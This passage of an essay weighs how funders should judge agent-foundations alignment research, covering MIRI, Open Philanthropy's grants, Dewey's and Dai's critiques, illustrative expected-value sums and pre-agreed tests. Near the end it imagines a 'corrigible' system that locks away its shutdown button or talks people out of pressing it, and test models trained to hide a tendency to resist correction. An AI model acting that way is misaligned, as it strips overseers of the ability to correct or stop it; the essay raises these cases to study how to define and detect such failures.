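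Agent foundations makes few empirical predictions, so this standard needs adapting. The closest thing to a prediction is a use that researchers name in advance. If they promise a theory for checking AI systems and ten years later point instead to a term that caught on, they are doing roughly what Lakatos accused the Marxists of doing. MIRI instead said that progress had been far too slow. Lakatos also gave a programme no credit for a prediction that its rivals made too, which is much the same idea as counterfactual credit.

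His standard is less useful for deciding when to stop, because he insisted that a degenerating programme can recover. Nonmonotonic logic seemed to be doing badly in 1989, but ending work on it that year might have prevented answer set programming.

Judging by the goal also requires a goal that researchers could miss. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* offers work "that will make it easier to develop aligned systems in the future", and almost any insight makes something easier. Kosoy's comments on the forum post contain a more definite set of targets:

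- Plan A is an exact definition of alignment and a practical algorithm, with a proof that the algorithm meets the definition, or at least evidence as solid as cryptographers have for their codes.
- Plan B is a proof for an algorithm that is too slow to use, plus informal reasons to think that a practical one behaves in the same way.
- Plan C is enough theory to describe exactly every way in which a system could fail, plus informal reasons to think that a particular algorithm avoids them all.

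Kosoy would use the best plan that is ready by the time competing AI projects become too dangerous to ignore. Rohin Shah, one of the main critics of agent foundations, replied that he was more optimistic about her work than about MIRI's, because her plans concern the system that people will eventually build. He thought MIRI's theories were at least one step further from that system.

### Counting what a failure leaves behind

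If a project has a one per cent chance of reaching its goal, a funder learns almost nothing about the team from its failure, because most good projects with those odds fail too. To judge the team, the funder has to look at what else it has produced.

A funder may also want a mixture of approaches. Rice and Manheim found that most people in these debates favour one, whatever else they disagree about. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that using several safety techniques adds little protection if they fail under the same conditions, so research on techniques that fail in different ways deserves special weight. The paper tentatively concludes that many of the techniques it reviews share failure modes, though they also vary a good deal.

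Suppose the best available technique fails in 20 per cent of the situations that matter. A second technique that fails in exactly the same situations adds nothing, even though it works 80 per cent of the time. A third technique that is mostly useless, but works in one in ten of the situations where the first one fails, cuts the failures to 18 per cent. Agent foundations could be like the third technique, since it makes assumptions that few other groups share, but those assumptions help only if it works in some of the situations where the first technique fails.

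Someone who funds a range of long shots should expect most of them to fail, so the by-products of those failures are a large part of what she is paying for.

Clearer questions are the by-product that even critics tend to value. Shah's example was the old remark that people could always just unplug a dangerous AI. He thought it important that researchers had explained what is wrong with this remark, because it directly concerns the safety of real systems. But clearer questions don't have to come from formal work. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, wrote under the same post that he was very excited about research that makes people less confused about agency, but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

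### Dewey's doubts and the replies

Daniel Dewey ran technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. In 2017 he estimated about a 20 per cent chance that agent foundations, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming that they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for the other research.

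Dewey looked for a case in which someone had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, and found none. Hutter's ideal agent was the closest thing to a test. Two accomplished researchers told Dewey that it had inspired their work, but he thought this was much weaker support than MIRI needed. He was also struck by how few AI researchers had taken up agent foundations. MIRI's unusual style might have put them off, but several of them liked its work on corrigibility, which had the same style.

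He saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could do something terrible only through a series of steps that people had endorsed.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that Hutter's agent had little influence because it combined ideas that the field was already using. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of what basic theory can do. He also worried about small mistakes early in a design. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a text string with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still fixing the resulting security holes decades later. Better theory might help AI designers avoid such mistakes, even if nobody builds a system directly from the theory.

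A reader of the exchange suggested temporal logic as a model. Programmers use it to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a file will eventually get it". It helps them with a kind of bug that is very hard to find by trial and error, though it doesn't address the program's speed or appearance.

Dai thought Dewey's comparison was unfair for a different reason. The rival approach was mostly Paul Christiano's work, and Dai estimated that it had received less than a tenth as much public discussion as MIRI's, so many of its faults might not have been found yet. Christiano answered that his ideas were concrete enough for people to attack, since he was already writing them as code, and that MIRI's approach would also face several of his problems.

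Dewey was right about what advanced AI would look like. Much of his remaining hope for agent foundations depended on future systems being very different from the neural networks of 2017, but today's systems are not very different. His preference for learning from people has been tested less fully. Developers train their models on human examples and approval, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make a very capable system safe.

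Despite his doubts, Dewey wanted somebody to fund agent foundations at about its existing size, partly because few other funders would. He also took by-products seriously, expecting most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety grants at the time to come from bringing knowledgeable people into the field. But he thought agent foundations was worse at this than other alignment research, because so few AI researchers were interested in it. Counting by-products therefore does not always make a funder more favourable to formal work.

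### By-products that do harm

Some by-products might make the problem worse. According to Rice and Manheim, Dai has argued several times that agent foundations could speed up AI capabilities, and he gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. One of his examples was Hutter's agent, which he thought would fail because its decision theory is wrong. Publishing the correction would help anyone who wants to build a powerful agent of that kind, including people who don't care whether it is safe.

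One person who replied to Dai accepted that the research might increase the danger in any given year, but thought it was still worth doing because it lowered the chance that nobody would ever solve alignment. He guessed that this chance was 97 per cent without early research and 95 per cent with it. Another suggestion was to do the work in secret. Dai answered that secrets are very hard to keep and that secrecy would also remove much of the benefit. Helpful and harmful by-products both spread mostly through open publication.

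So far there is little sign that the theorems have made AI more capable, since developers don't seem to have needed a better decision theory to improve their neural networks.

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, describes a less obvious kind of harm. Suppose the leaders of an AI company understand one safety problem but not a second. They are unlikely to release their system while the first looks unsolved. If somebody solves it, they release the system sooner, leaving less time to deal with the second. If somebody instead explains the second problem to them clearly, they wait. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem clear is almost as good as solving it.

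If Dai is right, agent foundations should get more credit for its concepts. Corrigibility and deceptive alignment gave people names for worries that had been hard to explain. But the argument depends on leaders holding back whenever they can see an unsolved problem, and a company with competitors close behind may not hold back. Dai also mentions a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve the obvious problem first to learn how to solve the obscure one. One commenter distrusted the general argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly.

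### How Open Philanthropy decided

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to measure MIRI's progress directly, using five of its best recent results, which MIRI chose. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics shared the reviewing, and Dewey spent about 100 hours on the research agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss the work. They judged that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning.

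MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. It may well have been right. But researchers who expect bad reviews either way make it very hard for outsiders to find out when their programme is failing.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and gave it $500,000 instead. Several of its reasons for the grant were by-products of MIRI's work. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, when very few other people were. It had inspired or helped other researchers, and it might bring more people and more varied ideas into the field. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's way of communicating had done some harm by making some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

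It said that support after a fuller review in two years would probably require a stronger case for the research, impressive results from a newer programme on machine learning, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". The last condition is so broad that almost any by-product could have met it.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support after only one year with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, described in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. One enthusiast is fairly weak evidence, because a funder who asks enough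 experts will usually find one. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would not normally make such a grant on this basis alone.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $7.7 million. It saw the basic arguments for and against much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. With money left from an earlier grant, this brought its support to $4.38 million a year for two years, which MIRI (2020) estimated at roughly 60 per cent of its expected budgets. The annual support had grown almost ninefold since 2016. By then, however, MIRI was putting most of its effort into research it kept secret, so the increase is not a judgement on agent foundations in particular.

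### A sum with invented numbers

None of these decisions came with a published calculation, but a simple one with invented numbers shows what the disagreement is about. In this example, a full solution to alignment is worth 100 points, and a formal project has a 0.01 chance of achieving one. The project also has a 0.5 chance of producing a useful by-product worth 4 points, and any such by-product has a 0.3 chance of arriving in time to matter. The expected harm from speeding up AI is 0.2 points.

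| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.01 × 100 | 1.0 |
| By-products | 0.5 × 0.3 × 4 | 0.6 |
| Harm | | −0.2 |
| Total | | 1.4 |

Even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, the goal is worth more here than the by-products. If the chance is one in a thousand, the goal is worth only 0.1 and the total falls to 0.5, of which the by-products supply 0.4. Nobody can tell from a research agenda which of these two chances is right, which is one reason people who have read the same papers disagree so much.

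Timing affects the total even more. If the chance that a by-product arrives in time is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the by-products are worth 1.8 and the total rises to 2.6.

To rank the project, the funder has to do the same calculation for competing projects. Suppose a more practical project has no chance of solving the whole problem, but has a 0.8 chance of a by-product worth 3 points, a 0.9 chance that it comes in time, and the same expected harm of 0.2 points. It scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or about 2.0, which is higher than the formal project's score only if formal by-products usually come too late. A fuller calculation would also subtract from each by-product's value the part that other people would have produced anyway.

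### When AI writes the proofs

In 2026 AI systems proved several famous open problems in mathematics, often with a version of the proof that a computer could check. Somebody first writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language, and the AI writes the proof in the same language. A small, well-tested program then checks every step and rejects any that are wrong, so nobody has to trust the AI. This is especially useful in alignment research, where people may want help from systems whose motives they are unsure of.

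This lets a few people with good ideas try dozens of conjectures in the time that one used to take, and find out much sooner that something is impossible. A programme that fails in a month wastes far less time than Hilbert's, whose group worked on consistency proofs for about ten years before Gödel's theorem.

The effect on lag is smaller. Suppose a by-product takes ten years: two to find the right definitions, three to prove the theorems and five for somebody outside the field to find a use for them. If the proofs take a week, the by-product still takes about seven years. In answer set programming, the proofs were never the main delay, since the people who proved the result about kernels took years to see its use. AI might help people find uses by searching for practical problems with the same structure. But the systems that write the proofs are also bringing advanced AI closer, so the time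 left before it arrives may shrink as fast as the lag.

Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't show which definitions to use. Suppose we call a system corrigible if it shuts down whenever somebody presses its button. A system can satisfy this definition by locking the room that contains the button. An AI could prove that the system is corrigible, and the checker would accept the proof because it only compares the proof with the definition. If we add that the system must not block access to the button, it can satisfy the new definition by talking people out of pressing it. Somebody has to notice that these systems are not what we meant by corrigible.

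A fast prover can help us notice what a formalization implies. It could have worked out in an afternoon that Carnap's rule gives every general law zero probability in an infinite world. But Carnap would still have had to decide whether to accept this, as he did, or change the rule, as Hintikka did. We could ask an AI to make that kind of decision too. In alignment, though, that means trusting its judgement about what people want, and the original problem is whether we can.

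If Dai is right about company leaders, formal proofs carry a further risk. A computer-checked proof that a system is "safe" sounds reassuring to somebody who has not read the definition of "safe". If the definition is poor, the proof could bring the release forward without making the system less dangerous.

### Tests to set in advance

When theorems are cheap, a funder can't learn much by counting them. She can learn more from tests that she and the researchers agree on before the work starts. For a three-year grant to define corrigibility exactly, they might agree on these:

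- Before the researchers begin, people outside the project describe twenty situations and record whether a corrigible system would behave as described. The researchers don't see the list until they have published their definition, which should then give the same answers in at least eighteen cases.
- By the end of 2029, two groups that have no money from the funder and no history of working with the researchers use the definition or a theorem about it to do something they could not easily have done otherwise. Citing it in an introduction doesn't count.
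- Another team trains ten models, some with a hidden tendency to resist correction. People who use the new theory find more of the faulty ones than people who spend the same time on ordinary tests.
- The researchers name a result that would persuade them to stop.

It would help to ask supporters and sceptics beforehand how likely the project is to pass each test. Suppose supporters give a 60 per cent chance that two outside groups will use the definition by the date, and sceptics give 10 per cent. Someone who starts out thinking the two sides are equally likely to be right should end up about 86 per cent confident in the supporters if the project passes (0.6/(0.6 + 0.1)) and about 31 per cent confident if it fails (0.4/(0.4 + 0.9)). She would learn little from a test that both sides expect the project to pass.

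The date is the hardest part to choose. None of the four older programmes would have passed a test of outside use even after ten years, so a funder who supports mathematics for its own sake should set a much later date or none at all. But a by-product that arrives in 2050 is worth very little to a funder who wants to reduce a danger she expects within ten years.

A programme that fails the tests need not lose all support, because it can recover, and a small field that loses all its funding may lose the few people who understand it. The funder could keep paying one or two researchers and agree on new tests with them. Those researchers should have to pass a test they failed the first time before she pays for a larger team again.
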